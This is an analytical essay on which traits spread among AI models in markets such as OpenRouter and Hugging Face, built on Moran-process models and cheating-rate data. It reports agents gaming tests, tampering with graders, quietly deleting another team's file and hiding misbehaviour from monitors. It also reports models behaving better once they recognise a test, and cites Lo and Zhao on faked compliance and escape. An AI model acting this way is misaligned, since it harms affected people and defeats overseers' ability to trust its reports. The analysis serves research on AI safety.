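Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, is a website where visitors read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Their votes reward presentation as well as substance. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang found in *Does Style Matter?* (2024) that length and formatting influenced votes, with length having the largest effect. When they corrected for style, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

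*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found another distortion, which is that a few large developers could test many private variants on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Publishing only the best result raises a developer's score even if all the variants are equally good. With 27 equally good variants and a standard error of 10 points on each score, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high.

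The large developers also got more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of such data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A developer with this data can therefore train a model to please voters without making it much better at anything else.

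Voters selected the style and developers trained for it, but it is less clear whether the style also wins slots. Llama 4's results suggest that a high rank alone doesn't. An experimental variant that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place in April 2025. The version developers could download, Llama 4 Maverick, came 32nd when the site added it, and it was among the models that kept no lasting group of users in Aubakirova and colleagues' data.

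LMArena has since tightened its rules on submissions and made the style-corrected ranking its default. App makers can also use information other than votes. OpenRouter now publishes scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis beside its usage charts, along with results from tests it runs itself.

Models that score high on such tests aren't obviously used more. In mid-September 2026, OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* listed the ten models with the highest Artificial Analysis scores and the ten with the most tokens, and no model was on both lists. The Stochastic Parrot's automated analysis *Does a model's benchmark score predict how much it's actually used?* (2026) compared scores and monthly tokens for 26 models. Models that scored ten points higher had about 14% fewer tokens, but the uncertainty range runs from half as many to one and a half times as many.

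That analysis is biased because it covers only models already in OpenRouter's top 50. If low-scoring models usually fail to attract users, excluding those models hides the relation between score and traffic. The analysis shows at most that, among popular models, something other than the test score determines which ones get the most traffic.

### Low price

Much of OpenRouter's growth in 2026 went to cheap models. Between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, paid token use rose 44-fold while spending rose 7.6-fold, so the average price per token fell by 83%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). The average can fall because developers cut prices or because customers switch to cheaper models, and only switching would be selection for cheapness.

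Estimates of price elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%, vary widely. A 2025 comparison across models by Aubakirova and colleagues implies about 0.06. EconoTimes reports 5.5 for the second quarter of 2026 and 1.2 for the fourth quarter up to mid-November.

These figures measure different things. The 2025 comparison didn't separate price from quality. The 2026 figures compare one period with another while AI use was growing for many other reasons, so they probably exaggerate the effect of price. In the latest four-week comparison, use rose by 39% and spending hardly changed, so the average price must have fallen by about 28%. Either a strong response to price or steady growth in demand during a price war could explain the increase in use.

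Better evidence comes from a model that was available at two prices at once. OpenRouter ranks the free and paid versions of a model separately. In a week of late October 2026, the free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash processed 12.6 trillion tokens, more than ten times its total for the week before, while the paid version processed 1.47 trillion. Differences in quality can hardly explain why customers used the free version nearly nine times as much.

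On the last day of that week, the free version was no longer in the daily top ten, so it had fewer than 0.63 trillion tokens, compared with a daily average of 1.8 trillion over the week. The paid version doubled overnight to 0.68 trillion. Some users apparently switched to the paid version, but most of the traffic went elsewhere or stopped. This is the clearest case here of users selecting a trait, although it covers only one model in one week, and the free version may have had usage limits that also affected the totals.

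Traits that tend to accompany a low price will spread with it. A cheap model may be small, fast, less thoroughly trained or more likely to take shortcuts, and a customer who chooses it only for its price gets those traits too.

### Cheating rates beside usage figures

Outsiders now measure how often AI models cut corners. On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests on AI models. One test gives 20 models ordinary tasks to carry out as agents and reports the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios.

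Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and overstepping a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

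OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. The table shows some of the results alongside usage on OpenRouter. The October figures are for the week of October 19 or the seven days closest to it.

| Tested model | Runs with cheating | Use on OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 0.8% and 1.1% | All OpenAI models: 18.5% of requests in October |
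| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 7th in October, with 8.2 trillion tokens; all Anthropic models: 5.5% of requests |
| Z.ai's open-weight model | Between 16.6% and 44.1% | All Z.ai models: 10.7% of requests in October |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 10th in mid-September, with 2.4 trillion tokens |

The figures show no relation between cheating and use, but too few models appear in both sets of figures to reveal a moderate one. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did not come out until November, so OpenAI's October requests went to other models. Of the ten models with the most tokens in late October, news reports about the tracker name only Claude Opus 5.5.

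The figures make it unlikely that customers quickly abandon a model that cheats a lot. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in about five runs out of eight and was still popular enough for the top ten. It had dropped out by late October, but its usage may well have grown, because tenth place by then required 5.2 trillion tokens, more than twice the model's September total.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the highest cheating rate in the test, also gained users who never chose it, because Google redirects requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2.5 Pro to it. Its position in Google's product range and its low price explain why it replaced them, without assuming that any user prefers a model that cheats.

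Users may not notice cheating. The person who asked for more disk space got it, and the harm fell on the other team. If cheating makes a task look finished, it could raise a model's apparent success rate and lead people to use the model more. Customers also could not have consulted Gray Swan's rates when they made these choices, because the usage figures predate the tracker.

Developers don't want cheating either, but their training methods can produce it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) links the problem to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. If the scoring has a loophole, training reinforces any behavior that exploits it. Cheating is therefore another trait that comes along with something the developer did select.

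### How far to trust the cheating rates

The differences at the top of Gray Swan's list are small compared with their uncertainty. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its rank among the best seven means little. The gap between those seven and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too wide to be due to chance.

A bigger problem is that a model may recognise the test. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 4.1% on Gray Swan's test, the same as Opus 5.5. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time on a task designed to tempt it to cheat. When a sentence was added saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

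On a set of such tasks that peralice's group is developing, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. These results took only a couple of days to produce, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they hold up, a low score can partly reflect a model's ability to recognize a test, and a market that rewarded low scores would favour that ability as well as honesty. Eicher's simulated alignment test similarly favoured beliefs that scored well and did harm.

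The British government's AI Security Institute runs its own tests for cheating, which it defines as any action that breaks the rules or goes beyond the scope of the task. It uses a language model to search the records for cases. Because the model can miss some, the institute presents its rates as lower bounds.

Gray Swan also has commercial interests in this field, since it sells private tests to the developers it ranks. It pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

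### Who pays for safety

Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, expects demand for safer models. In an interview quoted by InternetUA, he says that a company about to run an open-weight model for its staff wants to know that the model behaves reasonably by default. He hopes the tracker will start a race to the top. This is a forecast, and Kolter sells safety tests, so spending data are a more useful guide to what buyers do now.

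Anthropic's customers pay a premium for its models. The company received only 5.5% of OpenRouter's requests in October, yet users spent more there on its models than on Google's until November 30, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). Anthropic's newest models are among those that cheat least, but they are also among the most capable, especially at programming. A company that pays more for an agent that finishes the job correctly may be buying skill, honesty or both. Separating the two would require comparing equally capable models that have the same price but different cheating rates.

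Google's overtaking of Anthropic on November 30 doesn't suggest that buyers put honesty first. Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026) reported that Google's share of combined spending on the two companies' models rose by more than ten percentage points in a week, to 51.5%, after the launch of Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of Gray Swan's runs, about two to five times as often as Anthropic's two newest models.

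Google's models did better, though, on a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Given 15 different attacks, Gray Swan had a 2.3% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Argon at least once and a 2.5% chance with Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude models came close behind. The chance was 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A company whose agents read e-mail from strangers could sensibly choose Gemini for safety, while one whose agents work unsupervised on internal files might choose GPT-6.2 Astra for the same reason. Because safety consists of several traits, no single r could describe its effect on copying.

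Some heavy users evidently don't consider safety when choosing a model. Space Bunny Alpha ranked third on OpenRouter for the 30 days to late October, with 46.9 trillion tokens. Its developer was listed only as "stealth", so customers could judge the model's answers and price but not its maker's safety record.

### Derivatives without safety training

Some people deliberately remove safety training from models and upload the results to model hubs. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) identified 8,608 repositories with language models modified in this way, less than half a percent of the models on Hugging Face at the time. The 20 modified models that Sokhansanj tested complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified ones. More than half of the repositories used GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. The top 5% of uploaders accounted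 for over 60% of the downloads.

The uploaders added this trait deliberately, so selection by users isn't needed to explain its presence on the hub. Downloads show that some users want it, but establishing that it raises a model's relative fitness requires comparing the model with other derivatives of the same parent, of the same size and in the same format.

Safety training can also be lost unintentionally. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that further training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Counting only the repositories that advertise this change misses these models. Okasha's problem could therefore arise in practice, because refusals could fade along a lineage even if they make developers more likely to build on a model.

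Hubs can remove a model they consider dangerous, however popular it is. In 2022, Hugging Face disabled access to GPT-4chan, which its maker had trained on posts from a message board known for hate speech. Disabling access stops new downloads from the hub but leaves existing copies in place.

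## What the measurements imply for engagement and safety

How far a trait spreads depends on its relative fitness (r), the shape of the network and who can put a new model at the source. The download, usage and retirement records describe the network shapes fairly well. They give no value of r for any trait, so the calculations below use invented values, and the resulting percentages are illustrations, not estimates for a real market.

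### What comes back to the centre

Copies return to the centre of a star but not to the source of a one-way network. Developers get derivatives, distilled outputs and usage data back from users of their models, but only some of these count as copies.

A derivative counts only if somebody at the centre builds on it. A fine-tune that just sits in a public repository has captured nothing.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's answers. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) lists distillation, along with deployment, as a way model lineages replicate. The copy is partial because the new model learns the original's behaviour but doesn't receive its weights. Distillation can also link two rival developers who would otherwise be separate sources, but download and usage records don't show how often this happens.

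When someone presses the thumbs-up button in ChatGPT, the rating changes what OpenAI trains for next. Usage data like this affects selection at the source, but the network stays one-way because no copy of a model goes back to OpenAI.

### Four kinds of platform as graphs

| Platform | Slots | How copies travel | What returns | Who fills the centre | Closest shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Apps and machines that run a downloaded model | From developers, often through repackagers, to users | Derivatives, few of which anyone builds on; download counts | A few developers | One-way, with a small upstream group |
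| App store | Each app's default model | From each app maker's server to that app's users | Ratings and downloads of apps | Each app's maker | None; many small one-way networks |
| Router, customer names the model | The model name in each app's requests | From app to app, by imitation | Usage rankings | Nobody | Roughly well mixed |
| Router, automatic choice or "latest" alias | The same | From the router company or developer to the apps | Usage data | The router company or developer | One-way |
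| Developer's own app | Each user's default model | From the developer to all users | Ratings and usage data | The developer | One-way, single source |

A few developers, rather than Hugging Face itself, are at the centre of Hugging Face's network. They sometimes build on one another's work, and copies mainly move outward from them. Repackagers form a layer in between and have become more important, as shown by the fivefold rise in the use of quantization that Longpre and colleagues found. Each layer is wider than the one before it, so a hub isn't a funnel. It would become more like a star if large developers regularly based releases on outsiders' fine-tunes. Even then, many more copies would probably flow out than in. In Abbara and Bitbol's model, when 100 copies flow out for every one that flows in, a better variant has only about 4% of the chance of taking over that it would have in a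 well-mixed population.

In an app store, each app's maker controls the source of a small network. App makers can imitate one another without the store, and this imitation links their networks at the sources.

The router is the least obvious case. Suppose an app maker reads OpenRouter's usage ranking and picks a model with probability proportional to its share of the apps times its appeal. This is the same as copying the model of another app chosen at random, with more appealing models favoured, so the population is well mixed even though everyone looks at one central chart. If everyone instead copied only the top model, a new model used by one app out of 100 would never be copied, however good it was.

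App makers evidently consider models further down the list. Aubakirova and colleagues found that MiniMax went from no traffic to substantial traffic in one quarter, and that the surges around major open-weight releases lasted beyond the first weeks. They also found that open models without frequent updates tend to lose share. Regular releases from a developer therefore still matter on a router, even though customers can choose freely there.

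A developer's own app is the clearest case of one-way distribution. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 reached every ChatGPT user within two days, and no user could send a different model back. The market has several such apps, each with its own source, so no variant can take over all of them unless the developers copy one another.

None of these platforms is a star graph in the full sense. A star could still form if many app makers imitated a prominent company's choice of model and that company watched their choices in turn, so the results for stars remain a useful limiting case.

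### Two traits in a market of 100 slots

Suppose that ending each answer with an inviting question, an engagement trait, makes a variant spread 5% faster than the incumbent (r = 1.05). Suppose also that asking for confirmation before deleting files, a safety trait, makes a variant spread 5% slower (r = 0.95). Each variant starts in one of 100 slots, chosen at random.

The table gives illustrative chances of a takeover. For the two pure versions of the star, they come from exact formulas, Chalub's for copying first and Brewster and colleagues' for removal first. The last column assumes that both kinds of variant arise equally often.

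| Structure | Engagement trait, r = 1.05 | Safety trait, r = 0.95 | Engagement takeovers per safety takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well mixed | 4.8% | 0.03% | 150 |
| Star, copying first | 9.1% | 0.0005% | 20,000 |
| Star, monthly copying with retirements | 5.2% | 0.02% | 240 |
| Star, yearly copying with retirements | 3.2% | 0.14% | 23 |
| Star, removal first | 1.05% | 0.95% | 1.1 |
| Five upstream slots supplying 95 others | 1.1% | 0.9% | 1.2 |
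| One-way, single source | 1% | 1% | 1 |

For the two traits to take over equally often in the well-mixed market, developers would have to introduce about 150 variants with the safety trait for every one with the engagement trait. On the star with copying first, they would have to introduce about 20,000. A larger star would barely change the engagement trait's chance of taking over, which Chalub puts at 9.3% with 1,000 outer slots, but at that size the safety trait's chance would fall to about 3 in 10⁴⁶.

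The two rows with retirements use a rough rate of 0.05 per slot per month from the developers' records and assume that every slot keeps its model until the end. If each incumbent also makes one copy a month, only about one event in 21 begins with a removal, but that is still enough to cancel most of the star's effect. If each makes one copy a year, the star gives the engagement trait a smaller chance than the well-mixed population does. Both results fit Dew and Overton's limit, under which a star of 100 slots must suppress selection once slots empty more than a tenth as often as incumbents make copies.

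These figures also assume that new variants arise independently of copying. If they arise in fresh copies instead, most start in the centre, and the engagement trait's chance on the copying-first star drops from 9.1% to about 0.2%. The safety trait's chance drops by about the same factor, so the ratio between the two stays near 20,000.

### Amplifiers favour any trait that spreads

The same calculation applies to safety traits. A company whose agents read e-mail from strangers might choose models for their resistance to hidden instructions. In that market, the safety trait could have an r of 1.05, and the star would raise its chance of taking over from 4.8% to 9.1%. The structure that helps flattery spread among casual users could therefore also help caution spread among corporate buyers. The field evidence doesn't settle whether selection more often favors or disfavors safety traits, and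 the answer probably differs from one trait to another.

Concentration can therefore strengthen or weaken selection, depending on its form. Selection becomes stronger if many app makers exchange models through one central company, with copying first. It becomes weaker if ten large buyers replace 100 independent ones. In a well-mixed market of ten slots, the engagement trait takes over the whole market in 12.3% of cases and the safety trait in 7.9%, a ratio of 1.6, compared with 150 for 100 slots. If one developer supplies everyone and takes nothing back, selection among users no longer determines which variant wins.

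The order of removal and replacement limits how strong amplification can get. When removal comes first, a variant with r = 1.05 has at most a 51% chance of taking over on any network, according to Tkadlec and colleagues' upper bound. A rule that regularly empties every slot, such as a compulsory review in which the current model can't keep its place, would weaken selection for engagement and, equally, for any safety trait that customers wanted.

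### What control of the centre is worth

The 1% figure for one-way distribution, which follows from Hindersin and Traulsen's result for a single source, is an average over 99 starting places where a variant is bound to fail and one where it is bound to succeed. A developer doesn't choose its next default at random, so the average is a poor guide to any particular release. Whichever model the developer puts at the source gets all 100 slots, whether it is the more engaging model or a cautious one that would have lost nearly every open contest.

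A company at the centre of a star has much less control, because other slots can overwrite its choice. Brewster and colleagues' formula shows how little for a neutral variant that starts in the centre of a 100-slot star. When a share δ of events begins with a removal, its chance of taking over is

(1 + 98δ) / (9,604(1 − δ) + 198).

The resulting chance is 0.01% when no events begin with a removal, 0.6% at the mix that corresponds to yearly copying, and 7.7% when nine events in ten begin with a removal. It reaches 50% only when all of them do. The centre of a star is therefore powerful mainly in a market where hardly anyone switches before a model is withdrawn.

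In such a market, where a trait starts affects its chance of taking over far more than its fitness does. With the figures used here, the safety trait has a 49% chance of taking over if it starts at the centre, while the engagement trait has a 0.5% chance if it starts in an outer slot. A company that reliably put safer models in the centre could easily make up for a five per cent disadvantage in copying.

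### Platforms as selectors

The companies that run hubs, stores and routers influence selection even when they don't own the models. They decide which models to remove, how to rank the rest, which one a customer gets by default and which criteria an automatic router uses.

Removing a model from a hub only stops new downloads, but when a closed developer withdraws a model, every slot the model held is emptied. A default fills the slots of everyone who never chooses. Routing criteria divide traffic request by request, so they change a model's share without necessarily letting it take over.

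Suppose a platform ranks safe models high enough to raise their copying rate by ten percentage points, moving the safety trait's r from 0.95 to 1.05. The trait's chance of taking over then rises about 150-fold in the well-mixed market and 20,000-fold on the copying-first star. On the removal-first star it rises only from 0.95% to 1.05%, and in a one-way network it doesn't change. A safety ranking is therefore most useful where customers choose for themselves, as when they name a model on a router. Where a developer sets the default, the ranking helps only if it influences that developer.

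There are good reasons to expect platforms to use this influence for safety. A user who asks an agent to free disk space may never learn that it deleted another team's file, but a company serving both teams can hear from the one that lost it. Bad publicity also falls on a few well-known companies that can act fast, as OpenAI did when it began withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days. A tester or regulator who wants to change what millions of people use needs to persuade only a few companies, and a sole supplier can keep offering a cautious model that customers would have passed over if they had alternatives.

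The reasons for doubt are at least as concrete. OpenAI released that update because it did well in a small user trial. OpenRouter's published criteria for choosing hosts cover price, speed, failures and well-formed tool calls, but include no safety test. Central control also spreads mistakes as quickly as improvements. Google moved users of two older models to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which later cheated the most in Gray Swan's test.

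Safety tests cost money, and competitors can benefit from them for free. Lo and Zhao study this problem in a population where some people pay to tell helpful AI systems from unhelpful ones and reward the helpful ones. If everyone shares the benefit equally, the number of people who pay grows more slowly than the number who don't, and the practice dies out. If the payers keep part of the benefit, the practice can survive, but only once enough of them take part to change how AI systems behave. A router that tests models for safety is in a similar position because its rivals can list the models that pass, so it needs customers who will pay extra for the testing itself.

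On this evidence, platforms are likely to act against failures that cause a public outcry, such as the sycophantic update, and less likely to act against faults that users don't notice, such as an agent quietly deleting someone else's file. But the evidence is only a handful of cases, mostly at OpenAI and Google.

### How accurately people must reward safety

A platform that wants to reward safe models has to recognise them. Lo and Zhao calculate how accurately it would have to do so, using a model without a network. Each running copy of an AI system either spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people, which they call aligned behaviour, or is self-directed and spends everything on its own replication. In each cycle of training and deployment, a failure hits every copy of a lineage at once with probability p, for example through a flaw in the shared weights. People then restore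 an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures the accuracy of their judgement.

Aligned behaviour works as insurance here. It costs something in every normal cycle and pays off after a failure. If people offer nothing except restoration, and a lineage can't restore itself, selection favours some aligned behaviour only when

s > ((1 − p)c + p) / ((1 − p)c + 2p).

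With failures in 2% of cycles (p) and a cost of 10% (c), people have to judge correctly at least about 86% of the time. Below that, too much of their help goes to copies that did nothing to earn it. At 90% accuracy, selection favours aligned behaviour in about 8% of actions, and perfect accuracy raises this only to p/c, or 20%.

The required accuracy rises as AI systems depend less on people. If a lineage can restore itself a tenth as well as people can, the required accuracy is about 93%. If it can restore itself roughly a fifth as well, no accuracy is enough. Lo and Zhao call these thresholds theoretical conditions and not forecasts, because nobody can yet estimate their inputs.

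People may also restore a model for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 because users protested, many of whom valued it as a companion. In a replacement graph, such a response favors models that users become attached to.

Rewards in normal times work better than restoration. If people give rewarded copies extra resources worth a fraction B of a copy's normal yield, selection favours fully aligned behaviour whenever

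(2s − 1)B ≥ c.

Under this rule, a reward worth twice the cost of alignment is enough only if the judgement is at least 75% accurate. A reward smaller than the cost is never enough, however accurate the judgement. A higher ranking or preferential routing is a reward of this kind.

The next table applies the reward rule to the safety trait from the 100-slot market, which carries a 5% disadvantage, with a reward of 10%. Models without the trait receive the reward whenever the platform misjudges them. Lo and Zhao don't combine this rule with the Moran process, and the figures are again only illustrative.

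| Share of correct judgements | r of the safety variant | Takeover, well mixed | Takeover, star with copying first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.952 | 0.04% | 0.0007% |
| 60% | 0.971 | 0.17% | 0.02% |
| 75% | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 90% | 1.030 | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| 100% | 1.05 | 4.8% | 9.1% |

When a platform guesses, the safety variant does almost as badly as it would with no reward. Each improvement in the test's accuracy above 75% helps the variant more on the star graph than in the well-mixed market, but a test with accuracy below 75% does more harm on the star.

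Current tests may be less accurate than they look, because Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less on a task when a sentence identified the task as part of a benchmark.

### When penalties favour apparent compliance

A platform could also penalise models that fail its tests. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI system under a penalty π, the fraction of its offspring that a system loses when people judge it to be self-directed:

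- A self-directed system carries on as before and usually pays the penalty.
- A compliant system behaves as people want, at cost c, but sometimes pays the penalty by mistake.
- A display system remains self-directed and spends c_D on looking aligned.
- An escape system spends c_E on replicating outside the channels that people control.

If people misjudge a share ε of the self-directed and compliant systems, compliance grows fastest only when

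c / (1 − 2ε + cε) < π < (min(c_D, c_E) − c) / (ε(1 − c)).

Suppose compliance reduces a system's offspring by 10%, faking compliance (display) by 15% and escape by 20%, and 10% of judgements are wrong. Compliance is then the best strategy only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, systems leave more offspring by ignoring the rules. Above it, mistaken penalties reduce compliant systems' offspring so much that systems leave more by faking compliance. At a penalty of 90%, for example, a compliant system keeps 81.9% of its normal offspring, while a display system keeps 85%.

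A hub that deletes every model its test flags imposes a penalty of 100%, which is well above this range. Deletion could work if the hub improved the test. With an error rate of 5%, any penalty above about 11%, including deletion, favours compliance. With an error rate of 20%, only penalties between 16% and 28% do, and with 30%, no penalty works.

The burdens of complying and of pretending to comply matter just as much. If looking safe is less burdensome than being safe, the upper limit falls below zero, and no penalty favours real compliance. Nobody knows the size of either burden for current models, but some systems put considerable effort into deceiving their graders. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. About 700 of them also helped break into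 Hugging Face's live systems. Lo and Zhao also cite an experiment in which trainers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning, and the models learned to hide it.

Penalties and rewards also have to continue. Suppose a platform has made aligned models common and then drops its safety rules, so that alignment no longer brings any benefit to offset its 5% disadvantage per cycle. After 50 cycles, the ratio of aligned to self-directed copies would be about 8% of its starting value. Lo and Zhao take a cycle to last between three months and a year, so this would take about 12 to 50 years.

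## Where the Moran process and its graphs fail to describe AI models

An erosion of alignment that takes 12 to 50 years can finish only if little else changes in the meantime. The Moran process requires similar stability. It makes the following assumptions, all of which the market for AI models violates: a fixed number of slots with one occupant each, new variants that are random and rare, constant fitness, one parent per copy, a fixed graph, and enough time for one variant to take over.

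Some violations of the Moran process's assumptions only change the size of an effect, while others reverse it, so that a trait expected to spread declines, or a network expected to help better variants hinders them. Dalla Riva makes a similar distinction in a theory of competition between model lineages. Distillation, borrowed designs and deliberate engineering do little harm to the theory because they mostly speed up the search for the same goal. The theory becomes unreliable if a variant's fitness depends strongly on what else is in the population, if the tasks people care about shift quickly, or if engineers change what selection rewards.

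### A market that keeps growing

OpenRouter's traffic grew 35-fold in a year. In a growing market, some copies fill new slots instead of overwriting a model. Suppose one copy in five does. In the time an incumbent takes to make one copy, other models then overwrite its slot only 0.8 times on average, and a newcomer's chance of surviving the period when it is rare is

1 − 0.8/r.

For r = 1.1 this gives 27%, compared with 9% in a large market of fixed size. For r = 0.95 it gives 16%, compared with almost zero. The slower variant still loses market share, because the market grows faster than it does. The faster variant still has the better chance, but growth cuts its advantage to less than two to one, and inferior variants can survive for as long as the growth lasts.

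Pattni, Overton and Sharkey (2021), in *Evolutionary graph theory derived from eco-evolutionary dynamics*, relax the assumption by modelling births and deaths separately. Individuals reproduce and die at their own rates, so the population can grow or shrink. Evolutionary graph theory is the special case in which every birth immediately causes a death. They also found that a star graph can hinder better variants when individuals die naturally, which agrees with Dew and Overton's result on the intrinsic death rate.

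Growth in the number of running copies can also reverse a result. In Lo and Zhao's model, people have a limited capacity to restore AI systems after failures, so the expected help per copy falls as the number of copies rises. If that number can keep growing without help, aligned behaviour can eventually lose its whole advantage, even though neither its cost nor people's judgement has changed.

Because failures in that model hit a whole lineage at once rather than one copy at a time, selection favours the lineage with the highest compounded growth, not the highest average growth. A lineage that grows by 50% in one cycle and shrinks by 50% in the next has an average growth of zero, but ends with three quarters of its original copies. A single value of relative fitness, r, can't represent both average and compounded growth.

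### Several models in one slot

Many customers run several models at once. If an app uses Claude for programming and DeepSeek for role-play, the easiest fix is to count the app as two slots, one for each task. The theory then applies to each task separately, and none of its results changes sign.

When several models share the same task, for instance because an app divides its requests between them by price, each node of the graph holds a group, and redrawing the slots doesn't help. Abbara and Bitbol's model of bacteria in connected flasks fits this case better. A star graph with one individual per node amplifies selection, but a star of groups suppresses it when movement between the groups is frequent and the flows are unequal.

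An app may also have good reason to keep several models indefinitely. The biologist Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, trained three specialists from one 7-billion-parameter model, each on a different family of hard tasks. The best specialist got 41% of all answers right, and so did a model made by averaging the three. Sending each question to the specialist trained for it raised the score to 50%. When a set of models beats its best member by this much, no single model should be expected to take over, so the fixation probability is not a useful measure of the market.

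### Planned releases

Developers study the faults of one model and try to fix them in the next, so new variants are hardly random. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, AI systems that can evolve could likewise improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations.

If developers aim at what users reward, planning speeds up selection without changing its direction. If they aim at something else, the outcome depends on the graph, and planning matters most where selection is weakest. In a well-mixed market of 100 slots, a variant with r = 1.1 is about 300 times as likely to take over as one with r = 0.95, so the faster kind would still win far more often even if developers released ten of the slower kind for each one of the faster. Under one-way distribution from a single source, the same release bias would make the slower kind win about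 ten times as often, because users' preferences don't affect which variant wins.

Even unplanned changes can tend in one direction, as the shared edits in Hugging Face's family trees suggest. Claude's rewriting may have had such a bias in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, so Pilgrim and colleagues could attribute only three of the four changes in their two markets to selection. The exception was the rise in token use in the market that rewarded accuracy.

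Dalla Riva's theory allows for frequent and biased variation. In it, each generation replaces the whole of the previous one, parents reproduce in proportion to their fitness, and each kind of offspring has its own probability. The unit of selection is a trained model together with its lineage. Training a single model counts as development, like the growth of an embryo, and only the later decisions to copy, retain, modify or abandon the model count as selection.

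A laboratory version used very small language models trained on Lisp, a programming language full of brackets. The inherited trait was the share of training code that still had its brackets. Models trained without brackets couldn't distinguish valid code from code with the brackets scrambled, and the test that decided which models reproduced rewarded this ability. Over 25 generations, the average share rose from 47% to 89%, although no model was told which code was valid. Dalla Riva considers the theory's assumptions more plausible in such populations than in commercial markets. The experiment had no replacement graph, so it doesn't show what effect a star or a single source would have.

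### Popularity changes fitness

A popular model has more guides, compatible tools and tested prompts, which make it more attractive to the next app maker. Its fitness then rises with its share of the market. Suppose a newcomer is 10% better on its merits, and a model found in every slot copies 20% faster than it would if hardly anyone used it. If x is the newcomer's share, its relative fitness is

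r = 1.1 × (1 + 0.2x) / (1 + 0.2(1 − x)).

The newcomer's relative fitness is 0.92 at the start, reaches 1 when it holds 24% of the slots, and approaches 1.32 as it takes over the rest. In a well-mixed market of 100 slots, the newcomer takes over about 1% of the time, compared with 9.1% without the popularity effect. For a newcomer with no advantage on its merits, the popularity effect lowers the chance of takeover from 1% to 0.03%. Better newcomers still do better than equal ones, but selection favors the incumbent over both while they are rare.

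In the simplest cumulative-advantage model, each new user picks an AI model with probability proportional to its number of past users, and nobody leaves. If the incumbent has 99 users and an equally good newcomer has one, the newcomer's chance of ending up with more than half of all users is about 2 in 10³⁰. A newcomer that attracts users 10% faster would eventually catch up. If each of the incumbent's users attracts one more user a month on average, this would take 46 months, by which time the market would have grown by a factor of about 10²⁰. Such models suit counts that only go up, such as lifetime downloads. They are of little use for slots, where a newcomer can win by replacing the incumbent.

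Diffusion models describe how fast a successful product spreads. The best known comes from the marketing scholar Frank Bass, who published it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). If F is the share of potential users who have adopted the product,

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F),

where p is the pull of outside influences, such as advertising or a default setting, and q is the strength of imitation. The product reaches half its market after ln(2 + q/p)/(p + q). With p = 0.02 and q = 0.4 per month, that takes 7.4 months. If the developer also makes the model a default and thereby raises p to 0.2, it takes 2.3 months. The equation fits planned releases better than the Moran process does, but it leaves out rivals and the possibility of failure. It can therefore estimate the speed of a success, though not its probability.

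### Merged and distilled models have several parents

Each copy in the Moran process has one parent, but a merged model has two or more, and a developer can also distil several models into one. Descent then no longer forms a tree. A trait can reach every slot even if no single lineage does, so whether a trait takes over is a separate question from whether a lineage does.

Gilestro adapts population genetics to these cases. If a new model learns from the averaged output of four parents, and only one parent has some rare ability, that ability appears in the average a quarter as often as in that parent's own output. For rare abilities, having four parents is then no better than copying one of the four at random. Fleeming Jenkin raised the same objection to Darwin in 1867, arguing that if offspring were averages of their parents, a rare advantage would be halved in every generation and soon disappear.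 Genes are not diluted in this way because each one is inherited whole or not at all.

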